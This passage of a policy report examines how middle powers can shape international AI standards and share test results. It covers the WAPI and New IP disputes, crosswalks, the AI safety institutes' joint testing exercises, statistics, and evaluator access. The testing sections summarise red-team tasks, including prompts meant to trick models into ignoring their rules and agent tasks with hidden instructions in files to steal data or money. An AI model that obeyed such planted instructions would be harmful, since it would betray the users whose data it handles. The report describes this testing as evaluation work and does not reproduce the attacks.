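The ITU gives governments the most direct control. Laos and the United States have one vote each, which in principle favours small states, but the ITU's technical groups try to avoid voting. A few determined governments can therefore block a proposal, while even a large majority has trouble passing one.

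ISO's committees have two kinds of member. Participating members must vote and attend meetings, while observing members may comment but have neither duty. A project in a large committee such as SC 42 can start only if two-thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and at least five participating members each name an expert to work on it. A small country can therefore influence which projects start at little expense, because its one expert could be the fifth one needed.

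ISO standards take about three years to write, and committees typically revise them every five years. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) calls this pace particularly problematic for AI. The brief also points out that ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, whereas anyone can download the ITU's for free. If a health ministry makes an ISO standard compulsory, hospitals will therefore usually have to buy it.

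Governments have no seats in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), as Bucknall and colleagues explain. Anyone can join a working group, and its chair decides whether the participants broadly agree, often after asking them to hum. A newcomer from a small country can take part, but alongside people whom technology companies pay to do so full-time. Between 2010 and 2019, the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of the drafts. A government can influence the IETF only by paying good engineers and letting them argue as individuals.

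Suppose a ministry has three specialists who can each spend a quarter of their 220 working days on international work, or 165 days a year in total. Following one ISO document properly means reading drafts, consulting hospitals, joining calls and travelling to meetings, which might take 50 days a year. The ministry could then follow three documents, either all in one body or spread across three. The 50 days is a guess, but even if the real figure were half that, the ministry would still be unable to follow most of SC 42's work.

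### China's wireless standard, 2001–2009

Early Wi-Fi networks had weak encryption, which put off businesses and governments. In the United States, the IEEE, the engineers' association that writes the Wi-Fi standard, began work on a better method called 802.11i. China decided to write its own, and in August 2001 its information ministry set up a group of 26 members, including Huawei, Lenovo and the computer maker Founder (Gao 2008, *WAPI*). The group produced WAPI, a security method for wireless networks, which China published as a national standard on 12 May 2003.

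That November the government announced that from 1 December all wireless equipment made, imported or sold in China would have to use WAPI. It classified the encryption algorithm as a national secret and licensed it to eleven Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers would have to reach an agreement with one of these companies, many of which were their competitors. After foreign companies protested, the government gave them until 1 June 2004 to comply.

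The IEEE offered to build WAPI, the Chinese standard, into 802.11i to keep the market from splitting. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, threatened that its members would stop shipping wireless equipment to China, and Intel said it had no plan to sell chips that supported WAPI. On 3 March 2004 the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative wrote to two Chinese vice-premiers. *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins 2004) quotes part of the letter, in which they argued that forcing foreign suppliers into joint ventures and technology transfer appeared to break China's WTO commitments. Rollins worked for an American industry association whose members had a great deal to lose, but the licensing rules she objected to are not in dispute.

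On 21 April 2004, China agreed to suspend the WAPI requirement indefinitely, revise the standard in light of comments from Chinese and foreign firms, and take its wireless encryption work to international standards bodies, according to the US trade representative's summary, *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004). Gao adds that Washington promised in return to ease some restrictions on high-technology exports. American pressure was not the only reason for the retreat. By April only Founder had a certified WAPI product, and two Chinese officials said that its equipment was too expensive and did not work with existing Wi-Fi. If the rule had taken effect in June, Chinese buyers would have had almost no certified equipment to buy.

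In July 2004, China took WAPI to ISO and IEC, where its national body had the same vote as America's. Three of the five Chinese experts due at a meeting in Orlando that November could not get US visas. At the next meeting, in February 2005 near Frankfurt, the organisers removed WAPI from the agenda on procedural grounds, and the Chinese delegation walked out. ISO eventually put WAPI and 802.11i to parallel ballots. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005), lists the voting period as 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006.

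WAPI lost by 17 votes to 8, and 802.11i passed by 24 to 3, IT World Canada reported. WAPI needed about 17 votes in favour. China's standards group accused the other side of "dirty tricks" without giving details, according to the Mail & Guardian. Some ISO members complained of intense lobbying. But in comments attached to their votes, members also objected that China had developed WAPI behind closed doors, had not disclosed some of its algorithms and had made it apparently incompatible with existing Wi-Fi, according to InformationWeek. WAPI's supporters had also declined to give working devices to companies outside China. To vote for WAPI, an expert from a country such as New Zealand or Norway would have had to trust a security method they could not check.

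ISO also usually accepted what the IEEE sent it on Wi-Fi. China had moved the dispute from the IEEE's engineers to a committee where each country had one vote, but this did not help it much. Many of those countries' experts already worked with the IEEE's standard, and their companies sold equipment that used it, so most of the voters had no reason to switch.

ISO and IEC deleted the project for WAPI, China's proposed wireless security standard, in April 2007. China proposed it again in 2009, but IEEE 802, the committee responsible for the Wi-Fi standard, replied that the evidence did not show serious security loopholes in the existing standard, and the second attempt also failed. The cipher at WAPI's core did better after China published it in 2006, allowing outsiders to examine it. ISO and IEC added the cipher to their international standard for encryption algorithms in 2021.

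In December 2005 China told government offices to give priority to domestic wireless technology. It could do this without breaking trade rules because it had made no WTO commitments on government purchasing. A middle power with a large public sector can use its purchasing in a similar way for AI, but a test that only public hospitals require will not change what private hospitals buy.

### New IP, 2018–2022

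The second Chinese proposal concerned the Internet Protocol (IP), which gives each packet of data an address and routes it across networks. The IETF maintains it. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked an ITU advisory group in Geneva to begin long-term work on a successor, which they called New IP. They argued that the existing protocols could not guarantee delivery times for uses such as remote surgery and could not easily connect very different kinds of network. An ITU group on the networks of 2030, chaired by a Huawei engineer, had been describing similar needs since 2018.

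Huawei's engineers had worked in the IETF for years and could have brought the proposal there. But the IETF expects working software and lets any engineer object, while the ITU gives governments the final say and plans its work in four-year periods. Moving the design of the internet's core protocol to the ITU would have been regime shifting in Morse and Keohane's sense, because it would have reduced the authority of the body already in charge.

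The IETF replied in March 2020 that it saw no evidence that the existing protocols could not evolve to meet the needs described, and warned that a competing design would harm the internet's ability to connect everyone. The same month, the Financial Times reported that Britain, Sweden and the United States feared New IP would split the internet and give state-run operators finer control over their users. European governments and the organisation that allocates Europe's internet addresses also opposed the plan. Western delegates told the newspaper that Russia supported it.

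The work never came to a vote. The ITU's technical groups could not agree to adopt it, and it had stalled by the end of 2020. The next ITU work programme, approved in March 2022 at an assembly delayed by the pandemic, did not include it. Chinese delegates later promoted some of the same ideas to developing countries under the name IPv6+.

New IP failed partly because few Western governments would have let the ITU redesign the internet, whatever the proposal said. Its sponsors also made it easy to refuse by asking for a new architecture before showing operators a problem that the old one could not handle. Operators would have had to run both architectures during a long transition. A more modest proposal to the IETF for guaranteed delivery times would have met less resistance, and the IETF already had a working group on that subject.

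### Why it matters which bodies count as international

China had a legal reason to want ISO's approval for WAPI. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on suitable international standards. Under the agreement, a regulation that follows such a standard and serves a legitimate goal, such as protecting health, is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily. If ISO had adopted WAPI, a Chinese rule requiring it would have been much harder to challenge.

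Peru, a middle power, has enforced the duty to use international standards against the European Union, one of the largest markets in the world. The EU once allowed only one species of fish to be sold as "sardines". A standard from Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards body, let sellers use the name for other species, including the fish that Peru exported, if the label identified them. Peru complained to the WTO and won in 2002, and the EU changed its rule.

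The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, but it does not list which bodies qualify. In 2000 a WTO committee added six principles, including openness, transparency, consensus and attention to developing countries. In 2012 the WTO's appeal judges ruled on a dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels. Mexico had relied on a standard from an agreement among tuna-fishing countries, but the judges held that it was not an international standard because new countries could join that agreement only by invitation.

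ISO, IEC and the ITU clearly pass that test. The International Network, with its ten members, almost certainly does not, so its test methods create no duty under the agreement unless an open body adopts them. SESEC reports that WAICO claims to be open to any state, but the judges also asked whether other countries recognise a body's work on standards, and WAICO has not yet done any such work. The IETF and the IEEE are harder to classify because they are open to individuals everywhere but do not have national members. The United States has long argued that the way a body works matters more than its name. EU law on standards lists only ISO, IEC and the ITU as international.

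Critics say that these rules reward countries for pushing standards through the ITU. A government that gets its preferred text approved there gains legal cover for making it compulsory at home, and other governments regulating the same subject are supposed to start from that text. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, and that countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* repeats a complaint that weak procedures have let low-quality or politically motivated proposals into the ITU, and that some large American companies left as a result. Their departure left fewer experts to object, which made the problem worse.

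Defenders of the system reply that misuse is rare. Most ITU standards cover subjects such as optical fibre and video compression, and New IP, the most ambitious political proposal of recent years, was not adopted. WTO judges have ruled on the duty to use international standards in only a handful of disputes, none involving an ITU standard. The duty applies only to governments that choose to regulate, and under the agreement developing countries should not be expected to use standards unsuited to their development, financial and trade needs. Since December 2019 the WTO has had no working appeals body, so a government that loses a case can usually block the result by appealing.

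The defenders have the better legal argument, but the critics' concern is more realistic in practice. A telecoms ministry with two engineers may copy an ITU text because it is free, official and ready to use, even if no trade rule requires it. Tripathi (2025), in *Geopolitics of AI Standardisation and its Impact on Fundamental Rights*, found that democratic countries had put language on rights into most new AI standards, but that proposals with an authoritarian leaning persisted in areas close to surveillance. The study is a master's thesis based on published documents, without interviews, so it cannot show how many of these proposals governments later used.

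### Where to take a test for AI

For a health ministry that wants a common method for testing X-ray software, SC 42 is the obvious place to start. The committee already has a standard for measuring the performance of programs that sort cases, it gives Indonesia the same vote as the United States, and its standards count as international standards under WTO rules. Chinese and American experts both attend, so a method it approves would be acceptable to sellers from either country. The drawbacks are that a standard takes three years and that companies that make AI products can afford to send more people to the working groups than the hospitals that buy those products. A small country that votes only at the end will have had no part in drafting the standard.

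The ITU suits a country that wants to be represented by its government rather than its standards agency. Officials in developing countries are familiar with it, and it has worked on AI evaluation before. From 2018 to 2023, the ITU and the World Health Organization ran a group on AI for health that included a team on detecting tuberculosis and was open to people from outside the ITU. But few leading AI developers send their best testers to the ITU, and a method they ignored would be of little use in checking their products.

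The ITU has also begun writing standards for AI agents, according to Bucknall and colleagues. MCP, the main protocol for such agents, belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each have a seat on its board through a class of membership that the charter caps at eight. One further seat represents the next tier of members. A ministry that dislikes how the protocol handles hospital records has no vote there. It would probably achieve more by paying two engineers to contribute security fixes to the protocol than by taking the issue to the ITU. New IP shows the risk of going to the ITU without the support of the people who build the software.

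Specialist testing skill is concentrated in the International Network, where members such as Singapore and Japan can compare methods directly with the British and American institutes. A small membership makes sense for testing the most dangerous capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) warns that tests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons can reveal sensitive security information to partners, and suggests that rivals could cooperate more safely on shared protocols and on ways to verify what others are doing. A test of whether software misses tuberculosis reveals no such information, so a government can develop it in public with anyone. Indonesia, which is not a member of the Network, should not wait for an invitation before testing medical products.

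Working through the OECD takes the least effort. A ministry can use its definitions and the reports that companies file under the Hiroshima process without sending anyone to Paris. The OECD makes decisions by consensus among its members and writes principles and questionnaires, so a ministry that needs a test method will have to look elsewhere.

WAICO offers Indonesia a founding seat, which the Network cannot. Its Council can create working groups, and an early member could propose one on testing medical AI in tropical countries, where tuberculosis is common and X-ray machines are often old. But SESEC notes that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, and that most of its members have limited technical capabilities. Chinese experts would probably do most of the drafting in such a group. Hospitals in Jakarta might still benefit from the group's tests, but regulators in Tokyo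 would give them little weight. Indonesia should therefore join for the training and not count on other countries accepting WAICO's tests.

The last option is a small group of willing states, like the working groups that Singapore has proposed. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates a group of like-minded countries high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and a global committee low on speed and expertise but high on legitimacy. The brief's ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they fit the record of both kinds of body. A small group can choose members with similar patients and finish a method in months. But it has fewer people to share the work, so a country that sends one expert with no time to spare will slow everyone down.

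Countries can work through both the small group and SC 42. Five governments could write a test method for tuberculosis software, try it on each other's X-rays, and then propose it to SC 42. If two-thirds of the voting members approved the project, the governments' five experts would be enough to staff it. A participating country can also submit a finished standard directly for a fast-track ballot, which is how China brought WAPI to ISO. To win that vote, the five would need to publish the full method and give other countries the software and sample images to try it, which China's delegation never did with WAPI.

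## Deciding whose test results to accept

A health ministry that has chosen a test for X-ray software still has to decide who may run the test. If Indonesia accepts only results from its own laboratories, every seller pays for one more test and the country's few specialists must oversee it. If it accepts foreign results, it saves that work but depends on testers it did not choose. The table lists six common ways governments rely on one another's work, from weakest to strongest. Under stronger arrangements, a ministry checks less for itself and has to trust others more.

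| Arrangement | What the ministry has to trust | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | The judgement of whoever matched the clauses | Two clauses share a topic but require different work |
| Common test method | That foreign testers follow the method, and that it covers every detail that matters | Testers fill the gaps in the method differently |
| Joint testing | The lead institute's software and marking guide | A fault in the shared tools affects everyone's results |
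| Accreditation of laboratories | The body that inspects the laboratory | A good laboratory takes on a test it does not understand |
| Mutual recognition | The other country's regulators and their supervision | Regulators sign the agreement but do not use it |
| Single certificate | One certifier, on behalf of every market | One bad decision reaches every buyer |

### How a crosswalk is built

A crosswalk matches each clause of one framework with whatever covers the same subject in another. The hard part is recording how well the clauses fit. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's method for this. Crosswalker, a project on mapping frameworks, lists the five relations the method allows: a clause can be equivalent to its counterpart, narrower, broader, partly overlapping or unrelated.

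| Ministry's rule | Foreign clause | Relation | What a seller who meets the foreign clause still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a person responsible for the program | Assign responsibility for the system | Equivalent | Nothing |
| Measure missed cases in Indonesian patients | Measure accuracy before release | Overlapping | Test on Indonesian patients |
| Keep the old version running for 90 days after an update | None | Unrelated | Everything |

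Published crosswalks, which match the items in one framework to those in another, often don't show how closely each pair fits. NIST (2025) gives only clause numbers in its seven-page crosswalk between its generative AI profile and AI Verify, the testing framework of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It matches nineteen American actions to the same Singaporean check, Accountability 9.10.1, so a company that has passed that check may have done the work behind all nineteen or only a few. An earlier crosswalk between the two countries' frameworks (NIST, 2023) matches a single American category, on policies and procedures, to checks under nine Singaporean headings.

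Some matches between standards are loose. A crosswalk between NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, supplied by Microsoft and hosted by NIST, pairs a NIST item on retiring AI systems safely with an ISO control on operating and monitoring them. The difference would matter to a hospital whose supplier withdraws its X-ray software.

IMDA (2023) announced that the Singaporean and American frameworks "are aligned", and Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the mapping as a guide to how adopting one framework can help meet the other's criteria. But NIST warns in its *Crosswalk Documents* that listing a crosswalk does not mean it endorses the other document, or that either document fully covers the other. Buyers should take this warning seriously, but mapping frameworks is still worth doing. Japan's AI safety institute compared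 Japanese and American terms in April 2024 and concepts that September, and a ministry that does the same will find out early where its own rules are unusual.

A crosswalk saves paperwork but cannot convert one test result into another. Even when two clauses use the same words, such as "test the program's accuracy", one seller may comply with 100 images from a single hospital and another with 10,000 images from twenty hospitals. This report's earlier assumption that a crosswalk recovers 70% of the benefit of matching is reasonable for management rules but much too optimistic for test results.

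### Three rounds of testing together

A common test method goes further because every tester follows the same steps. The ministry then has to trust that the written steps cover everything that affects the score, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes found in its first joint exercise how hard it is to write such steps. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, in October and November 2024.

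On a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but it scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. The teams exchanged code and logs and found that their software extracted the model's final answers in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they aligned these settings, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

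The British, Singaporean and American institutes deliberately wrote different instructions for a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States, whose institute had put the most effort into its instructions. None of the three made a mistake, but a ministry with a pass mark of 80 would have passed the model on the American result and failed it on the other two.

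In joint testing, institutes divide the work on a single test and examine each other's raw results. The Network's three exercises were successively more ambitious.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Refusing harmful requests; hacking skill | Agents that leak data or commit fraud; hacking skill |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four, not named |
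| Languages | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 |
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore and Japan; Britain for hacking | Singapore; Britain for hacking |
| Others that ran models | None recorded | Australia | Australia, France, South Korea, the EU's AI Office |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2025 members translated more than 6,000 prompts, with up to 699 in each language. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones, to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Another AI model marked every answer, and people who knew the languages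 then marked them again.

Human markers judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English. The automated judge's marks differed from the human marks on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Often the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge had accepted the warning. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the sample would need and suggested asking a lawyer. The judge passed this answer, but the human marker thought it encouraged an invasion of privacy.

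The Canadian team, which marked the Cantonese answers, found that one prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, although that copyright had already expired in Canada. Better marking cannot solve this problem, because two countries with different laws can run the same prompt on the same model and correctly reach opposite verdicts. A ministry that accepts a foreign result on privacy or copyright also accepts some of the other country's law.

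The hacking tests in February went more smoothly because Britain ran them all with one set of software. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports 800 attempts at one benchmark and 130,000 at another, which France had supplied. The members had agreed on the instructions beforehand so, unlike in November, they did not have to reconcile results afterwards.

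The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which carried out 156 tasks in each language with simulated tools (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). In some tasks the user asked for something criminal, and in others the request was harmless but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. The larger model behaved safely in 46% of cases on average and the smaller one in 23%. Those rates are far below February's, but the models and tasks were different, so the comparison shows only that agents are probably harder to make safe than chatbots.

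Automated marking was also less reliable in some languages than in others. UK AISI's official summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that one automated judge disagreed with human markers about 23% of the time on average, and the other about 28%. Disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% by language and was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin. A ministry therefore needs to know how the judge performed in the language its patients speak, because subtracting a fixed amount for leniency won't correct a foreign score.

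In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office changed one setting at a time. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the agent's tools made a significant difference. The choice of benchmark mattered most. The models were also sensitive to different settings, but the published accounts conflict. Seah and colleagues found that a higher temperature, the setting for randomness, hurt Model E but not Model F, while the summary reports the reverse. The mistake is small and easy to make, but it is a good reason for a ministry to ask for the full report and the logs.

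Joint testing shows partners how each other handles a difficult case, which no treaty can do, but it does not make them equals. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews what each member did in the published record of all three exercises. The leaders ran the models and wrote the marking tools every time. Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July 2025 exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the marking guide. The records don't show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles, and a report may say less about the work of members that did not lead. Still, a member that has never run the test would struggle to spot a fault in the leader's software.

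### What the 2026 guidance settles

When the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026, they had just completed their first guidance document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software marks. Much of its advice addresses the problems of November 2024. It advises evaluators to always use the same marking criteria and graders when they compare models. They may vary the instructions they give each model to see its best performance, but they should record every change and its effect.

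Under the guidance, evaluators should also tune their instructions on one set of questions and report results from another, so that the instructions aren't fitted to the questions being scored. They should compare an automated judge with human markers on a representative sample and keep complete logs. The logs should show which version of the model they tested and which company was running it, because the same model can have materially different abilities when different companies run it. A ministry may therefore find that a good result for a model hosted in Virginia doesn't hold for the copy that a hospital in Jakarta uses.

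The document also does not cover how to build a new test, interpret the results, or test a model's safeguards. It largely leaves agents to other publications, though many of its practices apply to them. The members' own exercises in 2025 were mostly about safeguards and agents, so they have agreed least in writing on the subjects they have worked on together most. The guidance sets no minimum number of questions and no level of disagreement at which an automated judge becomes unusable.

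According to UK AISI, members have not agreed how much freedom a report template should allow, whether every test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm, or what evaluators with little money should do first. A fixed template would be more useful to a country that wants to rely on others' tests, because the report is often all it will see. France's institute has since suggested starting from the decision the test will inform and asking which results would change it. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible except sensitive material, such as test questions on biological weapons, and Singapore's wrote about testing complete systems in realistic settings. Members plan to work on agents next.

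### When 12% and 18% may be the same result

Suppose two laboratories test the same hospital chatbot by the same method, each drawing 200 prompts at random from the same large bank. The first finds unsafe answers to 12% of its prompts and the second to 18%. A ministry with a pass mark of 15% would approve the chatbot based on the first report and reject it based on the second.

Some of the gap comes from chance in which prompts were drawn. For a failure rate *p* measured on *n* prompts, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. This is 2.3 percentage points for the first laboratory and 2.7 for the second. The square root of the sum of their squares gives a standard error of 3.6 points for the gap between them, so the gap of 6 points is about 1.7 standard errors. If the two laboratories were measuring the same failure rate,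 they would see a gap at least this large about one time in eleven, which most statisticians would consider too often to call the difference real.

If each laboratory ran 1,000 prompts and got the same percentages, the standard error of the gap would fall to 1.6 points, making the gap about 3.8 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 6,000 comparisons, so the difference would almost certainly have another cause. Two hundred prompts were too few to settle the question, since each laboratory would need about 550 to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points.

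The July 2025 exercise shows how easily a test can have too few tasks. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 40%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, and Seah and colleagues warn that a difference of 2 points is only about three tasks. The 2026 guidance suggests, as a rule of thumb, keeping 20–30% of the questions for the final result. On a 200-question benchmark, that leaves 40 to 60 questions. A failure rate of 15% measured on 50 questions has a standard error of 5 points.

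The ministry can't find out why the laboratories differ by testing more prompts. If the true rate is 18% and the first laboratory's automated judge misses one unsafe answer in three, that laboratory will report 12% however many prompts it uses. Judges in the joint exercises also misclassified answers, mostly by marking unsafe ones as safe.

Two countries that want to accept each other's results should therefore agree on the sample size before either runs a test. They should also agree that every report will include, at a minimum, the number of prompts and repeat runs, the standard error, the model's version and settings, the name of the judge, and how often the judge disagreed with people in each language. Without these details, a ministry can't tell whether a better score reflects a safer chatbot, a smaller sample or a more lenient judge.

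### Accreditation, mutual recognition and single certificates

Few ministries can examine every foreign laboratory themselves, so they rely on accreditation bodies. Assessors visit the laboratory, watch its staff work, and check its methods and records against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. They also compare its results with those of other laboratories that tested the same item. Since 2001, accreditation bodies have inspected each other under an international arrangement that now covers more than 100 economies. Reports from accredited laboratories in Tokyo and Jakarta should therefore be equally reliable, but no regulator has to accept them.

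Accreditation covers only the tests it names. A laboratory accredited to check whether an X-ray machine gives patients a safe dose may know nothing about the software that reads the pictures. To extend accreditation to AI, assessors need a method detailed enough to check a laboratory against, and the 2026 guidance leaves too much to judgement for that. They could organise comparisons by giving several laboratories the same model and prompts, as the three institutes did in November 2024. Singapore already has an accreditation scheme. Even in a sound scheme, the seller usually chooses and pays the laboratory, so if two accredited laboratories differ in strictness, sellers will learn which one is easier.

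Under a mutual recognition agreement, each country keeps its own rules but accepts tests or inspections carried out by the other country's approved bodies. A laboratory in one country can then test a product against the other's requirements before export. The United States and the European Union signed such an agreement in 1998, covering six sectors. It worked for telecoms equipment, where the tests are mostly instrument readings. The part on medical devices never came into full operation. For inspections of medicine factories, the two sides had to renegotiate, and American regulators assessed the inspectors of each EU country separately. They finished in July 2019, 21 years after the signing. These are two of the world's best-funded groups of regulators, so a government should not expect much from an AI clause in a trade agreement unless its regulators are willing to assess the other country's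 testers in the same way.

A country can also accept foreign results without asking for anything in return, as Singapore does when it relies on five other authorities' device approvals. This is quicker because only one side has to be convinced. Indonesia's treatment of American laboratories raises the same question, but it is less voluntary because it is part of a trade deal.

Under a single-certificate system, a product approved by one body can be sold in every participating market. The EU regulates medical devices this way, and the case of the French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse showed the system's weakness. A German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the company's quality system, which allowed it to sell breast implants throughout the EU. The company filled many of them with cheap, unapproved industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds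 of thousands of women around the world had received the implants. TÜV Rheinland had audited the company's procedures but had no general duty to test the implants. Authorities in other countries had relied on the certificate, so most had not checked the implants either. The EU has since made unannounced inspections compulsory.

A certificate for an AI product could become unreliable without any fraud. A certifier might approve the maker's procedures, the maker might replace the model inside the product a month later, and every country that recognizes the certifier's work would go on accepting the certificate. A government that joins such an arrangement should keep the power to test products already on sale and to suspend the certificate on its own territory.

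### What a repeated test costs

Suppose a test of a medical AI product costs $100,000 and the seller wants to enter six countries. If each country requires its own test, the seller pays $600,000. If all six accept one result, it pays $100,000. If the countries split into two blocs, and each bloc accepts only its own test, it pays $200,000.

| Arrangement | One version of the product | Four versions in a year |
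|---|---|---|
| Six separate tests | $600,000 | $2.4 million |
| Two blocs | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| One accepted result | $100,000 | $400,000 |

Going from six tests to two saves $400,000, and going from two to one saves only another $100,000. Most of the savings therefore don't require a worldwide agreement, and a middle power that cannot bring Washington and Beijing together can still gain a lot by agreeing with its neighbours. A country can also keep some local testing and still save. If the other five countries accepted the first result and each added a $20,000 check on its own patients, the seller would pay $200,000 in total, the same as with two blocs. Frequent updates make every arrangement more expensive, but the cost of separate tests grows fastest.

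Repeated tests also catch errors. If a laboratory passes a dangerous product one time in twenty and all six countries rely on it, the product has a one-in-twenty chance of reaching all six. If the countries form two blocs with independent laboratories, the product reaches all six only if both laboratories make the mistake, which happens one time in 400, but the chance that it reaches at least one bloc rises to almost one in ten. The laboratories are no longer independent if they use the same AI judge to mark answers. In November 2024, three of the institutes ran the same test, which is the only reason the institutes discovered that their software differed. If they had agreed in advance to accept Singapore's result, they would have recorded 89.9% as the model's score.

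A sensible compromise is to accept one laboratory's results for most purposes and have a second laboratory repeat a sample of the tests each year. Repeating one test in ten would add $10,000 to the average cost of a $100,000 test and give the countries a regular check on the laboratory they all depend on.

### Who gets to examine the model

All these arrangements assume that somebody has been able to test the product. An evaluator without access to a model cannot check its developer's claims, so a ministry that accepts the evaluator's report is accepting the developer's word. Access can also be partial. Adan and colleagues cite an AI Evaluator Forum standard under which independent evaluators need at least the freedom to put any question to the model, and ideally a view of its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over what they test and how they present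 the results. An evaluator who can only send questions and read answers can count failures but has trouble finding out what causes them.

The Network's exercises mostly avoided the problem by using models that anyone can download. That was practical for ten governments learning to work together, but it gave them little joint experience of testing the most important models before release. Such early access usually depends on the developer's consent. In November 2024 the American and British institutes shared results from tests they had run on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes the tests as "separate but complementary". Most middle powers, including Singapore and Japan, lack the EU's legal power to examine models, so they depend on agreements with companies, and the companies can set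 the terms or decline to renew.

Research on African evaluation projects shows the effects of depending on a company's goodwill. Adan and colleagues studied twelve projects from 2022 to 2025 and found no record that any had tested a commercial model before release or had access to one's internals. The projects' findings could therefore influence corrections but not the decision to release. Several teams relied on free credits from the companies whose models they were testing. They have to reapply when the credits expire, and none of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. In one project, which tested models in six African languages, OpenAI supplied credits and employed several of the co-authors. There is no evidence that anyone softened the findings, but researchers who need credits again next year have a reason to soften their criticism of the company.

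Only two of the twelve projects reached what Adan and colleagues call a high degree of independence. A Ugandan team paid for its computing with a foundation's grant, and a South African team used university computers and paid for cloud services itself. Both worked with models they could run themselves. Part of this result follows from the definition, which counts the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. But the examples suggest that a team with a modest budget can achieve considerable independence when the model is open.

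Medical software is an easier case than frontier models. One of the twelve projects was a Spanish study of software that reads fetal ultrasound scans, which researchers tested on 120 patients from hospitals in five African countries. The software was highly accurate after they adapted it using scans from a few local patients. The work ran on one ordinary graphics card, so computing power would not have prevented researchers from doing it in Kampala or Accra. But the African hospitals only supplied the scans, and all the analysis took place in Spain.

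A health ministry in Indonesia is better placed than those hospitals were, because it can make access a condition of purchase. The contract can require the seller to provide a local copy, pay for a new test after every major update, and let the ministry publish what it finds. The ministry also holds X-rays from Indonesian patients with confirmed diagnoses, which foreign laboratories need. It could let a partner's laboratory test on these X-rays, with the patients' names removed, in return for the full logs and a place for its own analysts on the testing team.

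## How Singapore and Japan have chosen

Neither Singapore nor Japan has a general law requiring companies to test AI systems before selling them. Both governments publish voluntary tools and guides, both belong to the International Network, and neither has joined WAICO. Singapore has put most of its effort into software for testing AI and a small industry of firms to run it, while Japan has translated international standards, written guides for evaluators and persuaded dozens of other governments to back a code of conduct.

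### What Singapore wrote for itself

Singapore borrows its risk classes for medical devices and relies on foreign approvals, but it has adopted very little AI testing unchanged. When IMDA released its AI Verify framework in 2022, it had no foreign approvals to rely on because no foreign authority was approving AI products in general. It organised AI Verify around eleven principles, including fairness, robustness and human oversight, which resemble those of the OECD and the European Union. A company using the framework answers questions about its procedures, supports the answers with documents and runs software tests on its model.

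AI Verify sets no pass marks. A company states what its system should do, and the tests measure how well the system does it. The original software tests programs that sort images or rows of data into classes, so the maker of a program that reads X-rays could use it to measure how much accuracy drops when the images are blurred. A health ministry would still have to decide how large a drop to accept.

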